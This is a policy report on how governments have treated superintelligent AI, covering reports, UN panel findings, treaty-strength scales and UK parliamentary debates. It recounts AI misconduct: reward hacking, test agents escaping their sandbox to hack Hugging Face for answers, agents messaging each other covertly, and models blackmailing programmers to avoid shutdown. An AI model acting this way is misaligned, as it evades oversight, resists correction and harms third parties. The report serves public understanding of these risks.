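# Government Policy on Superintelligent AI: What States Have Said and What They Have Committed To

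## What superintelligence means and what counts as a government commitment

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence that outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Government policy on it consists of what states have said about it and what they have bound themselves or others to do about it. The record includes official reports, parliamentary debates, bills, laws, summit declarations, work at the United Nations, and talks between the United States and China, and most of it dates from 2023 or later. Since 2023, ministers and UN officials have warned that advanced AI could escape human control, and in September 2026 legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Warnings do not bind anyone, and it is an open question how far they have led to duties that someone must meet and someone else can check.

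### The terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ, which matters when one is written into law. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a campaign text from an American nonprofit, uses the word for systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), gives a broader definition, with "most" instead of "essentially all". According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, the American bill's definition is broader still and would include AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks.

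In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control". Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide ban. His description makes loss of control part of what the word means, whereas a definition based on ability alone leaves it as a prediction that could turn out false.

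Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and people usually think of it as a stage before superintelligence. The AI education firm SmarterX instead defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as a human. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term doesn't refer to a fixed level of ability. A rule on frontier AI can therefore apply to existing systems, while a ban on superintelligence would, on most definitions, cover systems that do not exist yet.

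Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", in two words, as its name for AI in general, so an American document with that phrase in its title may have little to do with superintelligence in the sense above.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. An escape that staff notice and end within days is therefore a serious failure but not loss of control. Extreme risk covers human extinction, permanent loss of control and harm on a similar scale.

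### Why some researchers expect loss of control

The argument starts from how developers make these systems. In much of today's training, the model attempts many tasks, software scores the results, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They do not write the model's goals in code. This process produces a system that is good at getting high scores, and the developers hope that the behaviour that scores well is the behaviour they intended.

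AI systems do not always do what their developers intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a decade-old case in which a program learning to play a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the course. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one of OpenAI's newer, more elaborate cases, an AI agent (a model that carries out a long series of actions on a computer by itself) was asked to recreate a software package, but it found a way to copy the original and submitted the copy.

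Access to computers, information and money helps an AI system achieve almost any goal, and so does staying switched on. A system that plans well therefore has reason to acquire these resources and avoid being shut down, whatever its goal, even if it isn't hostile to people.

Developers would then have to set the goals correctly or notice in time that they had failed. Several of the people responsible for this work say they cannot yet do it for much stronger systems. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where alignment means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in full in Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well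 enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Testing is less helpful than one would like because current models often recognise when they are being tested.

The speed of AI progress makes this urgent. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their successors with little human involvement. If each generation arrives sooner than the last, people have less time to catch a mistake before the next generation inherits it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

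People dispute each of these steps. In an earlier essay, Amodei called it a "hidden assumption" that a powerful AI would fix single-mindedly on one narrow goal. A critic on the LessWrong page *On the Adolescence of Technology* replies that this is the conclusion of a careful argument, not an assumption. On self-improvement, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports the criticism that Anthropic has overstated what its systems can do. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the company's talk of slowing down was genuine, and that a pause was impossible anyway. He could be right about both motive and feasibility without refuting the technical argument.

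*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) attributes to sceptics the suspicion that talk of danger helps companies make their products seem all-powerful. This suspicion is likewise a good reason to discount what executives say, but it does not explain away the test results.

People also disagree about how fixed the risk is. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, rather than being set in advance like the odds of a dice roll. A government that accepts this has a reason to regulate how companies build AI, while one that thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, however carefully it is built, has a reason to forbid it.

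### Two public statements

Officials often refer to two short texts when they discuss extreme risk. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the first in May 2023, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which is largely why politicians quote it. The statement names a priority but no specific action, so a government can agree with it without committing to do anything.

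The second text, unlike the first, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists have reached a broad consensus that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Future of Life Institute launched it on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* presents the call as building on the Center's own one-sentence statement of 2023, and reports that it had over 50,000 signatories by then. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

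The prohibition is a moratorium, not a permanent ban, because it would end once stated conditions are met. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, disagrees: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The text doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, how much public support counts as strong, or who would declare that either condition had been met. The UN's scientific panel on AI is responsible for assessing evidence but has no power to make such a ruling. These gaps are not a serious flaw in a petition, but a legislator who copied the wording into a statute would have to fill them in.

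### The summer of 2026

The company Hugging Face hosts a large public library of AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

Fortune (2026) dates the entry to 9 July. According to OpenAI's later timeline, the agents searched outside services that day and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face went public first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". An alert at OpenAI led its staff to the agents on 19 July, and the next day the staff connected the agents to the intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) took responsibility for what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Its chief executive,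 Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" in a statement quoted by DW. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, concluded that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. By 26 August OpenAI was calling the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

According to OpenAI's August account, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up. They were supposed to work separately, but they improvised a way to leave each other messages, divided up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm". Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer because they wrongly concluded that the scoring required more, but the extra attacks gained them nothing.

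That persistence could support the idea of single-minded AI, but the agents also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests, which could support the opposing view. People had made mistakes as well. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. One internal team had seen some of the messages in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn of their significance.

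Some observers therefore see ordinary negligence. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks computer attacks, says the novelty lies in "the speed and autonomy of the operator" and the techniques are old. That seems right but incomplete. OpenAI did shut the model away once it understood what had happened, so this was not a loss of control in the full sense. But agents took a series of harmful actions that no human had directed, and their developer did not know for more than a week. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic has also disclosed three incidents in which its models got into real organisations' systems during tests, and that Meta has disclosed one.

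On 28 July, staff at the leading labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. In The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), he says of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing to self-improving superintelligence and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment. Hubinger replied on X that Coxon was correct and personally estimated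 a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, though he rated the danger from current models as low.

Coxon's evidence was narrower than the headlines suggested. After four months at Anthropic, he told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that a race would force it to cut corners later. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which weakens the charge that his warning was salesmanship. He suggested pacing agreements between labs or a temporary ban on certain advances in capability, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

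Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later. He said he had changed his mind about speed because of the acceleration described above and the Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but the other proposals required action by other companies or governments.

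Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he said that stopping or pausing AI development was both infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. His plan and the 2025 call for a prohibition are therefore rival policies, though politicians sometimes cite them together. Miotti argues that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction.

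Altman said that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that he added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from release. According to an opinion piece from Common Dreams, President Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

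### Obligation, precision and delegation

The companies' promises in that exchange were voluntary commitments, which no law enforces and a company can withdraw. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic withdrew one in February 2026, when it removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Government promises need the same scrutiny, and verbs like "commit" and "agree" do not reliably show how much a state has taken on.

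*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper by scholars of law and politics, grades international rules on three measures.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that a breach has legal consequences. The strongest form is an unconditional duty. Duties with escape clauses and duties only to "endeavour" are weaker, and the weakest form is a text whose signatories expressly deny any intention to be bound.

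Precision is how exactly a rule defines the conduct it requires or forbids. If a rule is very imprecise, nobody can tell whether a party has complied. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's requirement that its parties "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament is binding but very imprecise. AI rules often use thresholds to be more precise. A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a rule applies to a model, and a capability threshold is a level of tested ability that triggers a rule or a consultation.

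Delegation is whether the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply the rule. It can make up for vagueness. For example, American competition law forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", and courts have spent over a century working out what that covers. Most international rules have no such court, so the state that a vague rule is supposed to restrain usually decides what the rule means.

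The three measures can vary separately. Abbott and colleagues score a range of arrangements as high or low on each, among them these five:

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
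| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 | Low | Low | Low |

The Helsinki Final Act is the soft declaration in the table. Thirty-five states from both sides of the Cold War signed it, with undertakings on borders, security and human rights. They specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty, to make clear that it did not bind them in law. A state that broke it faced criticism and political pressure, but no legal claim. Its precision is moderate, but the table has only two grades. In AI policy it would be called a political declaration, meaning that states endorse it without taking on a legal duty. It goes further than an acknowledgement, which is an official statement that a risk exists, with no duty attached.

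The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, is hard to classify. It was a binding rule, meaning a duty with legal consequences for breach, and it was exact, requiring both sides to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years. Inspectors from each country visited the other's sites to count and watch. Yet delegation was low, because the inspectors worked for the two parties and no outside court could rule on a dispute. Inspection is a form of verification, the means by which one party can check that another is keeping its commitment. Verification has to be assessed separately from delegation, because a treaty can have strong verification without a judge, or a judge with no means of finding out what happened.

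Even this treaty, like most arms control agreements, let a party withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States withdrew in 2019.

The scale grades the form of a commitment, not its strictness. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave out whether states comply, so that the scale can be used to test whether harder rules work better. A low score doesn't prove that a commitment is futile. States often choose soft forms because they cannot agree on anything harder, and some of those forms harden later. The 1985 ozone convention bound its parties to little beyond general aims, but two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise and elaborate rules on the substances that destroy the ozone layer.

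## Official reports and security warnings

Before 2023, governments that mentioned superintelligence in official papers usually gave it a sentence or two. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016 by a committee of President Obama's National Science and Technology Council, concluded that long-term concerns about "super-intelligent General AI" "should have little impact on current policy". The committee agreed with most experts in industry that AI with general human abilities was at least decades away. It also argued that the government should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety and fund research on more distant ones, and that this near-term policy should be nearly the same whether or not the fears were justified.

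People now quote the committee's conclusion as a dismissal. The committee did dismiss the danger as a matter of policy, but it did not call the danger imaginary. Its conclusion depended on when such systems would arrive, so the argument is much weaker for anyone who expects them within a few years.

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose liability rules for robots. In a recital (an introductory clause that gives reasons and requires nothing), it noted a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, had written in an earlier draft that this could threaten humanity's control over its own creation and perhaps the survival of the species, but the Parliament left that warning out.

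In September 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government wrote in its National AI Strategy that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The strategy told officials to assess this risk but required nothing of the companies that might create it.

In October 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, discussed loss of control over AI in *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. According to the House of Lords Library, the office did not know how quickly AI would gain the abilities needed to undermine human control, or whether it would use them.

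### MI5 and the AI Security Institute

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gives a public speech each year on threats to the country. His speech of 16 October 2025 was mostly about terrorism and hostile states, but he said MI5 also needed to "scope out" future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (McCallum, 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, reprinted by the Hull and Humber Chamber of Commerce).

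McCallum said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype. He called himself a tech optimist and said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, but that it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm. He cited no evidence and did not estimate how likely the harm was, so his remarks are little help in judging the size of the risk. They show that the head of a security service thought the subject worth his staff's time and was willing to say so in public.

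Two months later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the government, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report drew on much more evidence, from AISI's own tests of more than 30 models over two years. It concluded that "some of the capabilities" a model would need to evade human control "are improving". In tests of whether models could carry out the steps involved in copying themselves to other computers, the success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

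AISI ran these tests in simplified environments and thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. It had not seen a model try to copy itself without prompting. The results therefore measured ability but provided little evidence about whether a model would use it. The Hugging Face incident seven months later did provide such evidence, because no human had told the agents to leave their test environment.

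AISI did not estimate the probability of loss of control, and no one was obliged to act on its findings. As of January 2026, the government still intended to establish AISI by statute but had not published a bill to do so.

The British government also commissioned the research organisation RAND to advise on what to do if control of AI failed. RAND's European arm reported in July 2025. It recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and that developers prepare containment measures they could use quickly. It also suggested that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. Commissioning the study went slightly further than acknowledging the risk, but it did not commit the government to following the advice.

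### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned a series of scientific reports on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the group of experts who write the reports. They review published research and do not run their own experiments.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described two ways in which people could lose control of AI. In passive loss of control, people stop overseeing AI properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes them to automate more than they can supervise. In active loss of control, the AI system undermines oversight, for example by hiding what it is doing. Someone might design a system to behave this way, or the behaviour might emerge unintentionally from training.

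The experts agreed that no AI system at the time could undermine human control, but wrote that some had "begun to display rudimentary versions" of the necessary abilities. They disagreed about future loss of control, which some thought implausible, some thought likely, and others thought fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Testing existing models could not settle this, because the disagreement was about future systems and how developers would train them.

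The next edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face incident. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The experts again judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

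Governments commissioned the report, but the experts had full discretion over what it said. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Line-by-line approval is slow and can weaken the text, but it makes it hard for a government to disown a sentence later. No government has approved any sentence in the AI report, so while it is good evidence of what governments were told, it offers little evidence that they agree.

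### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325. In February 2026 it appointed 40 experts from 37 countries for three-year terms, including two each from the United States, China and Germany. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

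The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI, so the panel's work would not cover a military system that escaped its operators' control. Under the resolution, the panel's reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel presents them at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and others that the United Nations says is not a regulatory or enforcement body.

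In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" and that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act. The panel considered existing oversight unable to cope with models that fake good behaviour, pursue hidden goals or recognise when they are being tested.

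Some of the panel's evidence came from laboratory experiments in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also pointed to the growing use of AI to build AI. On one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers when the work took up to two hours, but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. Developers were reportedly using AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expected this to speed up progress, and the panel thought faster progress would make loss of control more likely.

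The panel mentioned superintelligence only once in the body of the report, in a sentence on how the meaning of "AI" has changed. It did not assess superintelligence as a separate risk, but came closest when it remarked that systems that "might eventually outsmart humans" are harder to control. The news agency dpa-AFX (2026) later overstated what the panel wrote by listing "so-called 'superintelligence'" among the risks it had identified.

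The panel did not say how likely loss of control was. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That would be true of a small risk as well as a large one, though people sometimes hear it as a prediction. The panel's examples of questions on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions included jobs, productivity and biological weapons, but not the likelihood of losing control.

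It is also hard to tell where the members disagreed. Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). But the members did not have to endorse every point, and the panel did not publish individual dissents. The signatories could therefore include both people who think loss of control is far-fetched and people who expect it within years.

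The panel reported that companies mostly design their own safety tests, and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. Without independent testing of the kind used for medicines and aircraft, the panel wrote, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". A government that relies on such results may be acknowledging a risk whose size it cannot independently measure.

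### The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first short report on a single issue, the Hugging Face incident. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research. The incident provided evidence from real systems on a question the panel had mostly discussed using experiments and forecasts.

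*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, sets out two lessons. The immediate one is that there were lapses in basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities. The panel's "more insidious and grave concern" is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

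These lessons call for different remedies. Better network security would address the first but leave the agents' goals unchanged. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel explained why greater ability doesn't help with the second. An AI system that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge will usually make fewer as it improves, but if it is pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the user wants, better planning can make the unwanted behaviour worse.

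Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". That is a fair description, but the conditions can occur together without a severe outcome, as they did here. The panel itself did not predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. It also refused to treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would stay controllable.

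The panel defines loss of control more broadly than the International AI Safety Report, which requires that people have no clear way to regain control. The panel requires only that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The Hugging Face incident comes close to meeting this definition, even though OpenAI stopped the agents. Governments that adopt different definitions could disagree about whether the same incident was a loss of control, which would complicate any rule that required them to report it.

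The panel, which can only inform states, made no recommendations. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and other fields as options for governments. It did suggest that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security", because a failure in one company can spread across borders. The phrase is loaded at the UN because collective security is the job of the Security Council, which can bind states.

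The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report largely agree, but they are not fully independent, because Bengio leads both projects and the panel cites the 2026 safety report several times. The panel does bring in members from many more countries, and in September it added evidence from an incident that became known only after the safety report was written.

### National risk registers

A risk register lists emergencies that a government thinks it should prepare for. An entry in the register sounds more consequential than a paragraph in a scientific report, because someone is supposed to plan for each listed emergency.

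Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. The August 2023 edition listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running problem rather than a sudden emergency. It gave misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as examples of harm, and did not list loss of control as a separate risk. The January 2025 edition covered sudden emergencies and left chronic risks to a separate analysis.

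Even if the register listed loss of control, that would not create a legal duty to plan for it. In Britain, the duty to plan for emergencies comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which requires local bodies such as councils, emergency services and hospitals to assess risks and maintain plans. The register helps them decide what to plan for. The duty does not apply to ministers or AI companies. A council could prepare for hospital or power failures that an escaped AI system might cause, but it could do nothing about the training that produced the system.

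The United States has a stronger planning duty. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential threats, including those from emerging technologies, and to prepare a strategy for protecting civilians. RAND's 2024 assessment for the Department of Homeland Security covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The required planning is for the aftermath of a catastrophe, and the Act does not require AI companies to do anything to prevent one.

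### What ministers knew and what they decided

These papers make it difficult for governments to claim ignorance of the risk. The UN panel's preliminary report went to all 193 member states before the Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 July 2026. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Britain would have had difficulty claiming ignorance even earlier, since its government had put the risk in writing in 2021 and its own institute had reported test results by the end of 2025.

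The effect of the warnings is much harder to determine. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament that loss of control "warrants close attention". The following February he appeared with Bengio at the launch of the International AI Safety Report during an AI summit in India. A few days later he gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that international discussion since Bletchley had moved from "abstract, very long-term questions" towards harms that people were already experiencing, such as threats to children and violence against women. He called this "a very helpful shift".

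Narayan knew about the report, having just helped to launch it. His evidence to the committee fits three explanations. He may have accepted the report's findings and decided that present harms should come first, which is a defensible priority for a minister with limited time. He may have thought that AISI's work on future risks was enough for now, and he did tell the committee that Britain remained committed to that work. Or he may not have believed that loss of control was likely.

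The same hearing showed how little regulators could do in response to a warning. Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, asked which British regulators could block an AI system before release if someone identified a serious risk. Narayan cited the legal conditions on automated decision-making and said that most other regulators check compliance afterwards. AISI could test a model before release and help its developer reduce the risks, but he did not claim that it could stop the release. Learning whether AISI's findings ever led ministers to consider giving it that power would require their internal advice and cabinet papers, which the British government normally keeps closed for 20 years.

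## Debates and questions in parliaments

Members of the British Parliament repeatedly questioned ministers about superintelligent AI in 2026. The fullest exchange was on 29 January in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, where Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. The transcript is available on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record.

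Hunt used a Question for Short Debate, in which one member puts a question to the government, others give short speeches, and then a minister replies. There is no vote, so the debate does not commit the government to anything. Most speakers that afternoon had four minutes.

Five of the ten peers who spoke before the minister wanted a moratorium or a ban: Hunt, Lord Strasburger, Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee and the Bishop of Hereford. Of the other five, Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Lord Patel said that moratoriums don't work. Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible for now. Lord Markham feared that hostile states would ignore one, and Lord Stevenson asked the government to confirm that it had no plan to suppress the technology.

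### The argument and the minister's reply

The supporters argued that superintelligence may come soon, that nobody knows how to control it, that the harm could be irreversible, that companies cannot stop on their own, and that past treaties show agreement is possible. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior technology minister, replied to the points about timing and control. She treated competition as a reason for Britain to compete harder, and did not address irreversible harm or say whether a treaty was feasible. She never used the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence" in her speech, which is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

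Clement-Jones said that many experts expected superintelligence within five to 10 years. Tarassenko was more cautious. He put general-purpose AI at level one of a five-level Google DeepMind scale, on which AI at the top level outperforms all humans, and expected the next generation of frontier models to reach level two. Lloyd said "we cannot be sure how AI will develop" over the next five, 10 or 20 years. That is a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't answer the supporters' argument, which required only that superintelligence be possible soon. Anyone who is unsure about the next five years has to allow that it is.

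Clement-Jones told the House that "no method exists to contain or control smarter-than-human AI systems". The Bishop of Hereford described experiments in which "super AI" had threatened its programmers with blackmail to avoid being switched off. Those experiments were staged tests of ordinary models of the time, not superintelligent ones, but they are evidence that such behaviour can occur.

Lloyd did not dispute that control was unsolved. She said AISI had tested more than 30 models, was tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control, and was supporting a £15 million fund for alignment research. The government presumably accepts that the problem is still open, since it is paying for this research. Lloyd did not explain what would happen if a company built superintelligence before researchers solved the control problem.

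Tarassenko had already pointed out a weakness in relying on AISI, which tests models only when companies agree. He wanted the government to consult on legally requiring companies to open their models for testing. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, which seemed to support his concern. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked in the Commons about the report, putting the question to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham.

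Lloyd's main policy was regulation at the point of use, meaning that existing regulators supervise AI where people apply it in their sectors. Ofcom, for example, covers online services, and the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data. Clement-Jones had already objected that "You cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator". The Hugging Face incident six months later exposed a simpler problem with the policy, because the agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them, before there was any point of use to regulate.

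Strasburger emphasized irreversibility most. He said a superintelligence might seize power grids and communications so thoroughly that humans could never regain control, or might help a repressive regime stay in power for generations. Hunt quoted AISI's worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Strasburger also cited a 2022 survey in which, he said, most AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That is a generous reading, because the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the wording, and most of the researchers contacted did not reply. He added that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation, an argument that also holds at the 5% figure.

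Lloyd did not say how likely the harm was or whether people could undo it, which was her most important omission. Regulators can correct most mistakes after they happen, but the supporters wanted to act early because they thought this one might be an exception.

Hunt argued that companies cannot stop alone because each feels compelled to move faster when its competitors do. He and Foster both cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos the week before that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. The following month, Hunt wrote in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that "there are no signs that companies themselves can or will do this".

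Lloyd answered that Britain's "resilience and strategic advantage are based on our being competitive". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, interpreted this as a dismissal of the moratorium. Her argument has some merit, since a halt in Britain alone would not bind the leading American and Chinese companies, and a country with its own AI industry probably has more say over international rules. But every country in the race can reason the same way, so it is unclear from her answer how the race would slow down.

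Hunt cited two precedents for a treaty, the nuclear agreements of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and said over 98% of countries had ratified the convention. Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol, wrongly claiming that every country had signed it within two years. Forty-six countries signed it, and the last UN member did not ratify it until 2009. The protocol is still a good precedent for agreement, though it shows that agreement can be slow.

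Markham replied that North Korea or al-Qaeda could build superintelligence in secret, because it takes far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and is easier to hide. Lord Goldsmith had given a reason to doubt this in an earlier debate, noting that the most advanced AI depends on massive data centres and on chips that only a few scarce machines can make. Markham's argument would be stronger if the computing power required fell substantially. He was also arguing against a unilateral moratorium, whereas Hunt had asked about an international one. Neville-Jones raised an objection that was harder to answer, which was that she expected the United States to block an international moratorium for as long as Donald Trump was president.

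Lloyd instead listed Britain's international work: a network of AI testing bodies that AISI coordinates, the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. None of them limits how capable an AI system may become.

Several peers who doubted a moratorium still wanted new rules. Neville-Jones wanted to require companies to report what they were doing and submit to audits, and Patel favoured "measured regulation" alongside other countries. Like Tarassenko's proposal for compulsory testing, these would have imposed binding duties without requiring a moratorium or American consent. Lloyd said the government was prepared to take further action but that she could not speculate about legislation.

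### Whether ministers' answers changed

Ministers answered questions on superintelligence in the Lords on three other days that winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international prohibition. On 26 January, Hunt asked about plans to regulate superintelligence, and on 3 February Baroness Berger asked when it would arrive.

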